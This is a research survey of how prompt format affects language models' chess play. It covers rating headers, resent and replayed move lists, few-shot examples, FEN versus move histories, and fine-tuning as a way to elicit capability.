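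Siu and Istead made a more controlled comparison while testing UniMaia, their system for playing chess in a style requested in an English prompt. They gave one of their baselines, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the same positions under two headers, each followed by the game's moves. One header named Carlsen and Kasparov, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. The other replaced the names with question marks and gave the players' ratings and the time control. The table shows how often the model chose the human player's move.

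| Source of the positions | Carlsen–Kasparov header | Players' ratings and time control |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess players rated 900–1100 | 43.4% | 44.6% |
| Lichess players of many levels | 52.2% | 53.1% |
| Over-the-board games, 2020–2024 | 55.3% | 55.1% |

In the first row, a header with ratings of 2900 and 2800 reduced the model's match with weak players' moves by only about one percentage point. The match should have fallen much more if the header had made the model play like a grandmaster. Even under that header, the model predicted these players' moves far better than Lc0, an engine network trained to play as well as it can, which matched them 32.5% of the time. The model probably inferred the level of play mainly from the moves in the game, as Karvonen's probes would suggest.

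This evidence concerns how often the model's moves match human ones, and a header could improve some moves without changing that match much. Names, ratings and time control also changed together, so the small differences cannot be attributed to any one of them. The ratings were not always the players' true ones, because Siu and Istead added 500 points for over-the-board games to account for the difference between official and Lichess ratings. This made the second header more similar to the first for strong players.

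Adding English text between the header and the moves had a larger effect. In one set of opening positions, the added text described the opening and gave its standard continuation. Although this continuation often contained the answer, the rate at which the model matched the human move fell from 64.3% to 51.9%. Siu and Istead replaced illegal moves with random legal ones, so replies that were not usable moves may account for some of this drop.

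In their other tests, leaving out the first ten half-moves of each game removed almost all the harm from English text. The text probably disrupts the game record while the move list is short, but matters little once the list is long enough to make the format clear. If so, names in a header would also have limited effect by the middle of a game.

In 2023, *ChessGPT* put different Elo ratings into the prompts of several models, including LLaMA, and found limited variation in the quality of their moves. The paper suggests this may be because the models did not understand how the ratings differ.

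Junkin and Nathanson tried over a dozen prompts on small Llama and Pythia models before training the models. One of the six best prompts had a header for a game between Magnus Carlsen and Stockfish, and others told the model it was a chess grandmaster. They report that the grandmaster wording worked best when the prompt also limited the model to the listed legal moves, but the prompts differed in several other ways. The models were too weak for a useful test. Llama found the engine's preferred move in about 0.6% of positions, while picking at random from thirty legal moves would find it about 3% of the time.

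### What a strong player's name could add

A header can at most direct a model to predict a strong player's move, which the model must still be able to compute. Karvonen's skill vector, for example, helped his models little in normal games.

*CHSM8* (2026) tested a more direct way of making a chess-only model resemble strong players. It took a model rated 1890 and trained 14 copies further, each on the moves of one player. Ten of these were current top players and four were historical. Each copy played 1,000 games against Stockfish. Twelve stayed within the base model's margin of error, and the Wesley So version was one point above that margin, at 1910. The Nakamura version moved furthest towards its player's style, but its rating dropped to 1850. If training on a grandmaster's own moves does not make a model stronger, a name in a header is unlikely to do so, unless the model was already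 playing below its ability.

A stated rating can have more influence on a model trained to use it. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess model that receives both players' ratings before the moves of every game. Its designers did not write the ratings as digits. They gave the model two special tokens, a weak one for 500 Elo and a strong one for 3000, and mixed them in proportion to the player's rating `k`:

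```
e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong
γ = (3000 − k) / 2500
```

Here `e_weak` and `e_strong` are the lists of numbers that represent the two tokens inside the model. For a player rated 1750, `γ` is 0.5, so the model receives an equal mixture of the two. During training, the rating always appears in the same place and helps predict the moves. This may not be true of the headers in a general model's training text.

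The evidence suggests that naming strong players or giving high ratings has no large effect on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's strength, though a moderate gain remains possible. No published test seems to isolate the header's effect on general models from 2025 and 2026. Siu and Istead published in 2026 but tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model, citing earlier observations that newer GPT models often play illegal moves. Current chat and reasoning models would also receive the header inside a message, not at the start of a document to continue. It is unknown whether a famous name makes these models play better.

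## Games in which the moves are repeated and example answers are given

People who played chess with ChatGPT in 2023 reported that games stayed legal for longer when they sent the whole move list each turn, or had the model repeat it, than when they exchanged single moves. In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight had OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o repeat the moves and also gave it example answers. With both changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

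### Resending the whole game

The obvious way to play chess with a chatbot is to send it a move and wait for its reply. Several players who did this with ChatGPT described similar games, in which it played a normal opening, then got the positions of the pieces wrong, then made illegal moves.

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, recommended what its author called a "magic prompt". The author had it from a friend, who had seen it in a comment on Hacker News. It told ChatGPT that it was a grandmaster playing Black who should win as quickly as possible. It also said that the user would supply the full game record before each move, and it asked for the next move in algebraic notation "with no other commentary". Every later message contained only the record so far, for example:

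```
1. e4 f5
2. Nh3 fxe4
3. Nf4 Nf6
4. b4 e5
5. b5
```

The author estimated that ChatGPT played at around 1000 Elo under this prompt and followed the rules for 20 to 30 moves before it started making illegal moves. The table lists all six games the author played with GPT-3.5, the older of the two models then available in ChatGPT. The Stockfish ratings are the author's approximations.

| Prompt | Opponent | Outcome |
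|---|---|---|
| Whole game resent | The author, playing a bizarre opening | ChatGPT gave checkmate on move 19 |
| Whole game resent | Stockfish level 1 (about 850) | ChatGPT gave checkmate on move 22 |
| Whole game resent | Stockfish level 2 (about 950) | Illegal move on move 33, when far ahead |
| Whole game resent | Stockfish level 3 (about 1050) | Illegal move on move 20, with material even |
| Ordinary conversation | The author, playing an unusual opening | No legal move by move 8 |
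| Ordinary conversation | Stockfish level 1 (about 850) | No legal move by move 14 |

The first game is weak evidence of strength because the author played badly on purpose, but a model that only repeated memorised games could hardly have got through it. In the third game, ChatGPT was two queens and a rook ahead when it tried to capture its own queen. Asking again didn't help in that game or in the fourth. The author also found that ChatGPT failed in the same way in a new chat containing only the prompt and the current record. A record of that length takes up about 100 tokens, so ChatGPT still had all the earlier moves available when it lost track of the position.

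Another ChatGPT user used nearly the same prompt to play GPT-3.5 against human opponents in 19 thirty-minute games on Chess.com. The user told the model that it was a grandmaster playing a stated colour, that its goal was to win in as few moves as possible, and that it would receive the full move sequence each turn. The user also asked it to give its move without explanation. The model won 11 games, lost 6 and drew 2, and finished with a rating of 1402.

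Illegal moves were rare, and the user treated each one as a resignation. One fully legal game lasted 61 moves. As the records grew longer, the model more often replied with several moves instead of one. Once it wrote ten moves that ended in its own checkmate, and the user opened a new chat and asked again.

### What these games can show

ChatGPT scored 12 points out of 19 on Chess.com, or 63%. With so few games, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way. ChatGPT may have been anywhere from 50 rating points weaker than its average opponent to 280 rating points stronger.

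Chess.com also uses Glicko, a system related to Elo that tracks the uncertainty of each rating, and its ratings come from a different pool of players. So the 1402 rating and the LessWrong author's figure of 1000 are not necessarily inconsistent. One critic of the Chess.com test added that ChatGPT knew far more opening theory than players at that level, which gave it good positions out of the opening and probably inflated its rating.

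The 19 games also have no comparison group. The user repeated the moves to GPT-3.5 in all of them and did not play a second set by exchanging single moves. The LessWrong post does include a comparison, but only two of its six games were conversational. Even if the prompt had no effect on how long ChatGPT could play legally, those two games would be the shortest of the six about one time in 15 by chance.

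Even a real difference between the two sets of games would not show that resending caused it, because the magic prompt also assigned a role, set a goal and forbade commentary. Any of these could have changed the moves.

Reports on GPT-4 conflict. The Chess.com user tried it in two games with the full move sequence and saw many illegal moves. The LessWrong author remembered that GPT-4 had needed the magic prompt some months earlier, but later found that it could play legally for a long time without the prompt. In one chatty game it checkmated the author in 24 moves but did not recognize the checkmate. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, or the results may differ by chance because there were so few games.

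At least for GPT-3.5, several people independently reached the same conclusion, which is stronger evidence that the prompt has an effect than any one of their samples. But players who tried resending the moves and saw no improvement had less reason to write about it.

### Letting the model copy the moves

Another LessWrong user instructed ChatGPT itself to repeat, at every turn, all the moves already made. It had to answer in two labelled lines, one with the PGN of the game so far and one with its best move. The user reported that models before GPT-4 could then play reasonable full games, which they had failed to do when exchanging single moves.

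The prompt for the older models also included the claim that they could consult Stockfish or a strong player such as Kasparov. The user thought this improved the models' moves. The claim did not seem necessary for GPT-4, whose output included a correction that it had no access to Stockfish.

When the model repeats the moves, a reader can find some of its errors by checking its copy against the real record. If the model got the history wrong or suggested an illegal move, the user either generated a new answer or sent the correct record. The user described such cases as rare, but the finished games leave out these failures and show how the model played with a person correcting it. They are therefore not directly comparable with Acher's games, in which one illegal output meant a loss.

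### Dynomight's comparison of models

Dynomight's first post, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, compared about a dozen models using the same prompt. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), the prompt told each model to be a chess grandmaster, use standard notation and choose its next move. The models, which ranged from a small Llama to OpenAI's, played against Stockfish on a very weak setting. All lost badly except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the completion model that Slatton, Carlini and Acher had found to be strong at chess a year earlier.

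For open models, Dynomight prevented illegal moves by generating the legal moves in each position and using a grammar to block any token that would not lead to one of them. OpenAI's service did not support full grammars, so its models got up to ten attempts to give a legal move. If all ten failed, the harness played a random legal move.

Allowing a model ten attempts at a legal move before substituting a random one can hide many errors. If the attempts were independent, a model that gave a legal move only half the time would need a random move about once in a thousand turns. Attempts often aren't independent, however, and the LessWrong author found that ChatGPT kept choosing the same illegal captures. Dynomight wrote that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct rarely suggested illegal moves, even late in the game, but critics on Hacker News wanted the frequency for each model. A Hackaday reader thought it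 unfair to force moves to be legal at all, because illegal moves were the main weakness of the models they had tried.

This objection applies more to the ranking than to the puzzle Dynomight found. Forcing legal moves and allowing repeated attempts helps weak models most, and those models still lost, so a stricter harness would, if anything, have widened the gap.

People proposed several reasons for the gap. Hackaday concluded that instruct models are better at following instructions because their developers tuned them to do so. But OpenAI tuned its chat models to follow instructions too, and they lost. A commenter on the first Dynomight post offered to bet that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was secretly calling a chess engine. Carlini's absurd games count against this, because they hurt the model's play and would not have affected an engine's.

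A better objection, from a commenter in *Rauno's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, is that some of the open models were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and which researchers don't normally test with an instruction. These models might have played better if the prompt had been written as a text to continue. All the models got the same prompt, but it probably suited some better than others.

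### Changing the prompt for chat models

A week later Dynomight published a second post with a partial explanation. In Willison's summary, a completion model naturally produces good next moves, but presenting the same task as a conversation makes the results much worse. If that is right, a better prompt should recover some of the lost strength, and Dynomight tried several prompts on OpenAI's chat models.

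Three few-shot examples gave what Willison calls "a huge boost in performance". One such example might pair the input `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.` with the output `Bb5`.

Three example moves cannot teach a model much chess, so they must have helped it use something it already knew, perhaps by showing that the right answer to a game record is the next move. They may also have reduced the number of replies that the harness could not parse. But if the second experiment kept the rule of ten attempts, fewer unreadable replies would not have raised the score much, and most of the gain would have come from better moves.

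The other change with a large effect was replay, which Dynomight called "regurgitation". Dynomight also combined replay with examples. In a game recorded on Lichess (2024), White is listed as `RegurgitateExampleAI`, running GPT-4o with examples.

By contrast, Dynomight reported that a list of legal moves made play worse, although the list was correct. The post does not establish why, but one possible reason is that a long list between the game record and the answer makes the prompt look less like a PGN file. Siu and Istead's result with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct fits this explanation, since English text before a short move list also reduced how well the model's moves matched human moves.

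Lists can help when the prompt asks for something simpler than chess. The best prompt that a Hacker News user, zswitten, found gave the model a list of legal moves, a few worked examples and a set of rules in order of priority:

1. Choose a move containing `#`, which marks checkmate.
2. Otherwise choose one containing `x`, which marks a capture.
3. Otherwise choose one containing `=`, which marks a promotion.
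4. Otherwise choose a pawn move, recognisable by its lack of capital letters.
5. Otherwise choose any move.

The model had to go through the rules in writing and use the one that applied. A program that writes `Qg4#` in the list has already found the checkmate, so the model only has to look for the `#`. A good result under this prompt would show that the model can follow rules about text, but it would be weak evidence of chess ability. The rules are also bad chess advice, because they recommend capturing a defended pawn with a queen.

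Dynomight's finding and zswitten's prompt are compatible, because a list may distract a model that can already continue a game record but help one that cannot find a legal move. Both reports concern early models, so benchmark ablations are better evidence for current ones.

Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Willison found those results less convincing than the ones from prompting. In the comments at Dynomight, a reader linked to a public message by an OpenAI employee. A reply took the message to mean that 100 examples could raise the chat version of GPT-3.5 to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If this second-hand reading of a short message is right, the chat model must have kept most of its chess ability, because 100 examples are far too few to teach the game.

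### Why replay might work

Under resending, the model has to begin its reply with a move, which probably happened in few of its training conversations. Under replay, it begins by copying `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`, which is easy. When it reaches the new move, the preceding text looks much like a PGN file, so the model can continue it as it would a game from its training data.

Repeating the moves may also help the model work out the position. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones. The model processes the moves once while reading the prompt, and writing them out lets it process them again with the complete record already in its context. Willison describes Dynomight's replay as a way for the model to reconstruct the state of the board.

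*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* offers two possible explanations for the effect of resending the game record. Its main guess is that a complete record resembles the games in the training data, which mostly lack commentary and are not split between two speakers. It also raises the possibility that the model stores the state of the game at each token of the record, so that redundant text allows more computation.

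Some observations support the explanation that these prompts help because they resemble PGN. When the game's moves were resent, the Chess.com user's GPT-3.5 wrote strings of moves if the record was long, and the LessWrong author's GPT-4 wrote moves for both sides from move 29 of one game. Both models had begun continuing a document instead of answering a message. The three examples also improved play although they contained no information about the current position, so rebuilding the board cannot account for all of Dynomight's gains.

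*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* provides a cleaner comparison. Fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo to play chess gave much better results when the game so far appeared as one block of SAN than when the moves alternated between user and assistant messages. The moves were the same, so the difference came from the layout. This supports the players who said in 2023 that resending the game worked better than exchanging moves. The result fits the PGN explanation well, but it does not rule out the other explanation, because the markers between messages could also make the position harder to track.

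Models did poorly in attempts to have them write out the position directly. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one player described a game in which GPT-3.5 tried to keep a FEN up to date. It had trouble from the start, made its first illegal move on move 7 and made many more from about move 13. Another player gave GPT-4 the magic prompt with a FEN and had it draw the board, but it still struggled to say which squares a knight attacked. Giving a model space to work out the position is evidently not enough if it makes mistakes while doing so. Copying a move list is easier to get right, so these failures don't show that replay works only because it resembles PGN.

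A direct test would keep the replayed moves but put a sentence between them and the new move. Much of the gain should disappear if replay works by imitating a PGN file, but most should remain if it works by giving the model a second pass over the game. The two-line prompt from 2023 comes close, since it put a label between the record and the best move, but its user had no version without the label for comparison. In another test, the user would send the record twice and the model would answer with one move, which gives the model a second pass without replay. No published experiment seems to have used either test.

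### How close GPT-4o came

Willison reports that Dynomight's prompts made GPT-4o "almost as good" as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher had tested GPT-4 the year before without giving it examples or having it repeat the moves, so his results may partly reflect the prompt. If better prompts closed most of the gap for GPT-4o, chat training had probably hidden much of its chess ability rather than removed it.

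"Almost as good" is hard to turn into a rating, though, because strong players score similarly against a weak opponent even when their ratings differ. Acher estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at about 1750, and Karvonen estimated that of Stockfish's lowest level at about 1300. If both estimates are right, the model should score 93% against that level. A player rated 100 points lower should still score 88%, and a few dozen games are too few to reliably tell the two apart.

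Games between the two models avoid this problem, and Dynomight ran some. On 19 November 2024, in round 8 of a series, GPT-4o with replay and examples won as White. Two days later, in round 7 of another series, the same setup lost as White (Lichess, 2024). On move 16 of that game, GPT-4o advanced a pawn in front of its king, which opened a diagonal that its opponent used to win a rook and two pawns for a bishop and a knight. Club players often make mistakes like this. With one win each, these two games are too few to show whether either model is stronger.

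How Dynomight chose the prompts also calls for some caution. When someone tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best, luck tends to inflate its score. If ten equally good prompts each played 50 games, for example, the best score would on average be about ten percentage points too high. Playing new games with the chosen prompt would correct for this.

It is also unclear how well GPT-4o could play at its best, because OpenAI did not release a completion version of it for comparison. If GPT-4o matched the older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the prompts may have recovered all of its chess ability, or it may have been capable of playing far better.

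Newer models may still need good chess prompts. In *Can LLMs play chess?*, a talk at PyData London, Ozsvald (2026) reported that GPT 5.2, Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7 and DeepSeek Terminus 3.1 each lost all six of their games to Stockfish at level 0. Six games is a tiny sample, since a model with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would win none of six about 9% of the time. Ozsvald gave the models a FEN, required moves in UCI notation and allowed three attempts at a legal move. Dynomight's best prompts had used SAN game records, so the losses do not show whether repeating the moves and giving three example answers would still help newer models.

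## Tests on single positions given as FEN, move lists and prose

Ozsvald's models lost when given FENs, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won when given game records, but the tests also used different models, opponents and rules. Testing single positions removes most of these differences. The experimenter chooses a set of positions, writes each one in two or more formats, asks the same model the same question each time and compares the answers.

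### What a fixed position controls

In a full game, the format also affects which positions the model faces later. If a model plays a different fourth move under a FEN than under a move list, the two games diverge, and one format may look worse only because it led to harder positions. Lesort and colleagues mention this problem with their own short games, where each prompt's average regret covers only the positions that the model reached under that prompt. Illegal moves add to the problem, because a game that ends with one on move 12 contributes no endgame positions.

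Testing each format on the same fixed positions keeps the difficulty equal, so a few hundred positions can reveal a difference that would take far more games to detect. The result also doesn't depend on the opponent's strength or on how the test harness handles illegal moves.

Tests on single positions can't show a model gradually losing track of a game. A move list also requires the experimenter to supply the earlier moves, and their quality may influence the model's answer, as it did in Carlini's absurd games. The result can also depend on the question asked, since a model can evaluate a position identically under two formats and still choose different moves.

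### One position as a FEN and as a list of pieces

Hu and colleagues asked six models to evaluate 500 positions, each given once as a FEN and once in their template prose. One of their positions was:

```
r3kbnr/pppb1ppp/2n5/1B2p1B1/4P3/2P2N2/PP3PPP/RN1q1RK1 w kq - 0 9
```

The description lists the pieces by type, starting with "White pieces: King g1; Rook f1, a1; Bishop g5, b5". It is more like an inventory than ordinary prose, and it doesn't mention openings, threats or plans.

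The models replied in JSON with an evaluation in centipawns from White's point of view. Both prompts included instructions to check first that the position was legal, and to give no number if it was illegal or the model was uncertain. The prompts were nearly identical apart from the position, though the one for descriptions added the instruction to "reconstruct the board mentally".

Hu and colleagues called a pair of answers consistent if the two evaluations differed by at most 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. They counted scores above 10,000 separately, because the prompt reserved such numbers for forced mates. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts and leaves out pairs with a missing answer or a mate score.

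| Model | Consistent | Inconsistent | Mate score | Answer missing | Consistent, all 500 pairs | Consistent, pairs with two ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 487 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 472 | 19 | 5 | 4 | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 465 | 31 | 0 | 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 441 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 88.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 299 | 115 | 9 | 77 | 59.8% | 72.2% |
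| Grok 4.1 Fast | 271 | 124 | 0 | 105 | 54.2% | 68.6% |

Kimi K2 Turbo ranks fourth or first, depending on how one treats missing answers. Many of its calls failed because of rate limits and timeouts, which are unrelated to chess, so the last column probably reflects its chess strength better. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the missing answers may be a format effect. In 102 of its 105 incomplete pairs, it gave a number for one description of the position but not for the other.

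The limit of 300 centipawns is generous, because an evaluation can change from a small advantage to a winning one without crossing it. The first version of the study proposed counting any difference above 100 as a failure. It also reported the average difference between the two formats, which was about half a pawn for Kimi K2 Turbo (36 centipawns), GPT-5.1 (48) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62), and larger for DeepSeek Chat (121), Gemini 2.5 Flash (261) and Grok 4.1 Fast (476).

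A model can give the same evaluation under both descriptions and still be wrong. In the position above, Black's queen has just captured on d1, and White can recapture with the rook on f1. A model that only counted pieces would miss the recapture and put Black about nine pawns ahead under both descriptions. Hu and colleagues compared the models with Stockfish on FEN input only, so their results don't show which description produces better evaluations. In the first version, the average error against Stockfish ranged from 330 centipawns for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 736 for Grok 4.1 Fast. For every model, this error was larger than the average difference between formats, although the two averages may come from different positions.

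Hu and colleagues also changed the positions, for example by mirroring the board from left to right or swapping the colours, and gave both versions as FENs. A correct evaluation should stay the same after mirroring and change only its sign after a colour swap. All six models were less consistent under these changes than under the change of format. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 73.2% of mirrored pairs and 71.0% of colour-swapped pairs, compared with 97.4% for the two formats. Its evaluations therefore seem to depend more on the pieces' squares and colours than on the notation. The positions in the format test may also have been more typical of real games, which would make them easier to evaluate consistently.

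### What the prose said

The study provides no evidence about move lists (PGN), although *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, a blog post on Lichess, describes it as a comparison of FEN, PGN and natural language. That description follows the study's first version, whose method section included a plan to query each model with all three formats. But the same section named FEN and natural language as the two main formats, and the results covered only those. The current version describes only FEN and the generated list of pieces.

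The two versions also described different kinds of prose. The first called for a short summary of material, king safety, piece activity and threats, deliberately without naming squares. Its sample description named the Sicilian Defence and gave the evaluation as slightly favouring White. A model could have answered from that description without knowing where any piece stood.

A prose summary of a position may leave out some squares and include an opinion. If a model evaluates the position differently when it receives this summary instead of a FEN, the cause could be the notation, the missing squares or the opinion. Siu and Istead's descriptions of openings had a similar problem, because they often contained the move that the model had to predict.

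The generated descriptions avoid most of this, but they still make the position easier to read. They name each piece's square, which a reader of FEN has to find by counting, and they group the pieces by type, which makes the material easier to add up. To separate these effects, an experimenter could use three prompts: a FEN, a list of pieces, and the same list with a sentence such as "White's king is exposed". Any difference between the first two would come from the presentation, and any further change with the third from the added judgement.

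### Reading a FEN and choosing a move

*ChessArena* tested directly whether models can read a FEN. Each of its 200 questions gave a FEN and the name of a square, and the model had to name the piece there and list all its legal moves. The square held a piece of the side to move in 144 questions, an opponent's piece in 37, and no piece in 19. The correct list of moves was empty for the opponent's pieces and the empty squares.

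The table shows three scores from this test. Piece match is the share of questions on which the model identified the contents of the square. Precision is the share of the moves it listed that were legal, and recall is the share of the legal moves that it listed. The last column shows how often models chose one of Stockfish's top three moves in a separate test of 1,000 positions, where the prompt included a FEN and a list of legal moves.

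| Model | Piece match | Precision | Recall | Top-three move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 32.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 37.6% |
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.0% | 87.6% | 87.3% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.0% | 87.5% | 87.4% | 26.7% |
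| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.0% | 14.1% | 18.8% | 13.4% |

Picking legal moves at random gave a top-three move 14.8% of the time. Maia-1100, a chess network designed to play like a human amateur, chose one 78.3% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 named every piece correctly and made almost no mistakes about how the pieces could move, but it chose a top-three move in only a third of positions. Its main weakness is judging which legal move is best, so a clearer notation could do little for a model like this. A more readable format might help Qwen3-8B much more, since it misidentified most of the squares.

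The reading scores may overstate how well the models read a whole board. If a model identifies each piece correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will read a 20-piece position without a mistake only 67% of the time. *ChessArena* makes a similar point about legal moves, since a player has to consider every piece and the errors add up. It found that only models with precision and recall both above 90% could play effectively without a list of legal moves. GPT-4.1 fell just short of this threshold, and without the list only 71.6% of its moves in the 1,000 positions were legal, compared with 98.0% for o3.

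A question about one square also directs the model to that square. Hu and colleagues gave their models 500 illegal positions under a prompt that told them to check for errors such as pawns on the first rank. DeepSeek Chat still evaluated 279 of them, including one with a white pawn on g1, where it gave White a score of 10,000. In *ChessArena*'s test, DeepSeek-V3 identified 97.0% of pieces when asked about their squares. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the contrast suggests that a model can correctly identify what stands on a square when asked and still fail to take it into account when answering another question. Some bad moves could therefore still result from reading errors that the 200 questions didn't detect.

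### A FEN against the moves that led to it

*ChessArena* uses FEN rather than PGN because a PGN doesn't directly show where the pieces are, and it cites the high reading scores in support. Those scores show that several models can read a FEN, but not that the same models would do worse with a PGN.

Another of their tests provides better evidence. They gave the models the same 1,000 positions in two forms, once with a FEN and once in what they call blindfold mode. In blindfold mode, the model receives the game as a conversation with one move per message and has to work out the position from the moves. The results below are for prompts without a list of legal moves. The first four models answer without a separate reasoning phase, and the last four are reasoning models.

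| Model | Legal move, FEN | Legal move, history | Top-three move, FEN | Top-three move, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% | 29.3% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% | 18.2% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 66.0% | 16.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64.2% | 75.3% | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% | 36.0% | 12.9% |
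| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% | 62.0% | 43.5% |

All four reasoning models did much better with a FEN. The other four produced legal moves at least as often from the move history. With 1,000 positions, the margin of error on a difference between legal-move rates is about four percentage points. The gains for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B-A22B are therefore probably real, but those for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 could be due to chance.

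The researchers read some of the replies to find out why. DeepSeek-R1 and the Doubao model tried to reconstruct the board and struggled, especially in conversations of more than 90 turns. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3 mostly continued from the last move, which the researchers describe as laziness and close to guessing. But these guesses were legal about three-quarters of the time, far more often than the moves DeepSeek-R1 chose after trying to rebuild the position. Models learn to continue game records from PGN files, so these three may have been using the same skill that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct showed in 2023 rather than avoiding effort.

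GPT-4.1 produced legal moves equally often in both forms but chose a top-three move far less often when given the move history. One possible reason is that the histories came from games between language models, many of them weak players. A model that predicts the next move in a weak game may predict a weak move, as Carlini's and Karvonen's results suggest. The researchers did not test this, for example by supplying a history of strong moves that led to the same position.

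The comparison may also be unfair to move lists. The histories averaged 47 turns of conversation, with the moves in separate messages. This layout also gave worse results when researchers fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo, so a PGN in one message might have produced better results than the history columns show.

When the prompt included a list of legal moves, all eight models chose top-three moves more often from the FEN than from the history, by margins ranging from 0.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 11.8 for o3. Without the list, the history had helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B-A22B mainly to produce legal moves, and with the list they no longer needed that help. Comparing FEN with move histories could therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model depending on whether the prompt listed the legal moves.

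Lesort and colleagues also write that the preferred representation varies between models, citing *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on whole games. They add that FEN worked well for their own models in preliminary experiments, but give no figures for the comparison. The clearest division in *ChessArena*'s results is between reasoning models and the rest.

### The arguments about FEN

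FEN may be harder for models to read than move lists, because they have probably seen less of it in training and because it compresses empty squares into digits. But it gives the position directly, so the model does not have to work it out from earlier moves.

The results give little support to the first argument for strong models. If GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 often misread FENs for lack of practice, a list naming every piece and its square should have changed many of their evaluations substantially, and it rarely did. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast changed their evaluations much more often, but they were even less consistent when the board was mirrored and the notation stayed the same, so their evaluations seem to be unstable in general.

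Training on particular arrangements of pieces may matter more than training on the notation. Hu and colleagues took 500 positions without pawns and rotated the board by 180 degrees, which doesn't change the value of these positions. The six models together declined to evaluate 355 of the original inputs (about 12%) and 1,367 of the rotated ones (about 46%). In most refusals on rotated boards, the model called the position illegal, often because it misread one side as having two kings. Hu and colleagues suggest that models rely on the usual order of a FEN, which in most games begins with Black's pieces and ends with White's.

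The same test bears on the argument about empty squares. Rotating the board by 180 degrees reverses the order of the characters in the first field of the FEN:

```
4k3/8/8/8/8/8/3R4/3K4
4K3/4R3/8/8/8/8/8/3k4
```

These two lines describe a simple rook position before and after rotation. They contain the same letters and digits, so both compress the empty squares equally. Compression alone therefore can't explain why the models refused to evaluate so many more of the rotated positions. It could still cause some of the errors on ordinary boards, particularly for a model like Qwen3-8B. Giving the models the same positions as board diagrams would test this, but neither study did so.

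The argument for FEN holds up well for reasoning models. When the prompt didn't list the legal moves, using FEN instead of a conversational history raised their share of legal moves by 11 to 47 percentage points. The argument doesn't hold for the other models, at least on legality, because they could continue the sequence of moves in a history without working out the position.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer model, played well from a FEN without any move history, though the prompt also listed the legal moves. In the short games that Lesort and colleagues ran, its accepted moves were on average 18 centipawns worse than Stockfish's best move, and half were within 3 centipawns of it.

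## Whether training removes the effect of format

The tests described so far used models that had finished training. A model that plays badly in one format may already have the skill but fail to apply it to unfamiliar text. If so, a short round of fine-tuning should bring all formats to about the same level. But if the skill is tied to the kind of text in which the model learned it, fine-tuning on another format would be more like learning the game again.

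The answer also matters to evaluators who want to estimate the limit of a model's ability. They may choose one reasonable prompt, fine-tune the model on good answers and assume that nobody else could get much better performance from it with similar resources. Researchers in the MATS programme (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) tested this assumption with chess in *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), the study mentioned earlier under its original title, *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*.

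### One message or many

The researchers tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model, with two groups of prompts. In the one-block group, a single user message contained the whole game so far in SAN. The basic system message told the model that it was a chess tutor, that a student would send it game histories, and that it should suggest a move at a 2000 Elo level without commentary. Some variants left out the rating or told the model which colour it was playing. Others added three sample outputs or repeated the instruction after the game record.

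In the move-by-move group, each move had its own message. The messages alternated between the user and the model, so half the moves appeared as the model's own replies.

| Prompt | How the opening moves appear |
|---|---|
| One block | `1. e4 e5 2. Nc3` in one message |
| Move by move | `e4`, `e5` and `Nc3` in three messages |
| Move by move, numbered | `1. e4`, `e5` and `2. Nc3` in three messages |
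| Move by move, prose | `pawn to e4`, `pawn to e5` and `knight to c3` in three messages |

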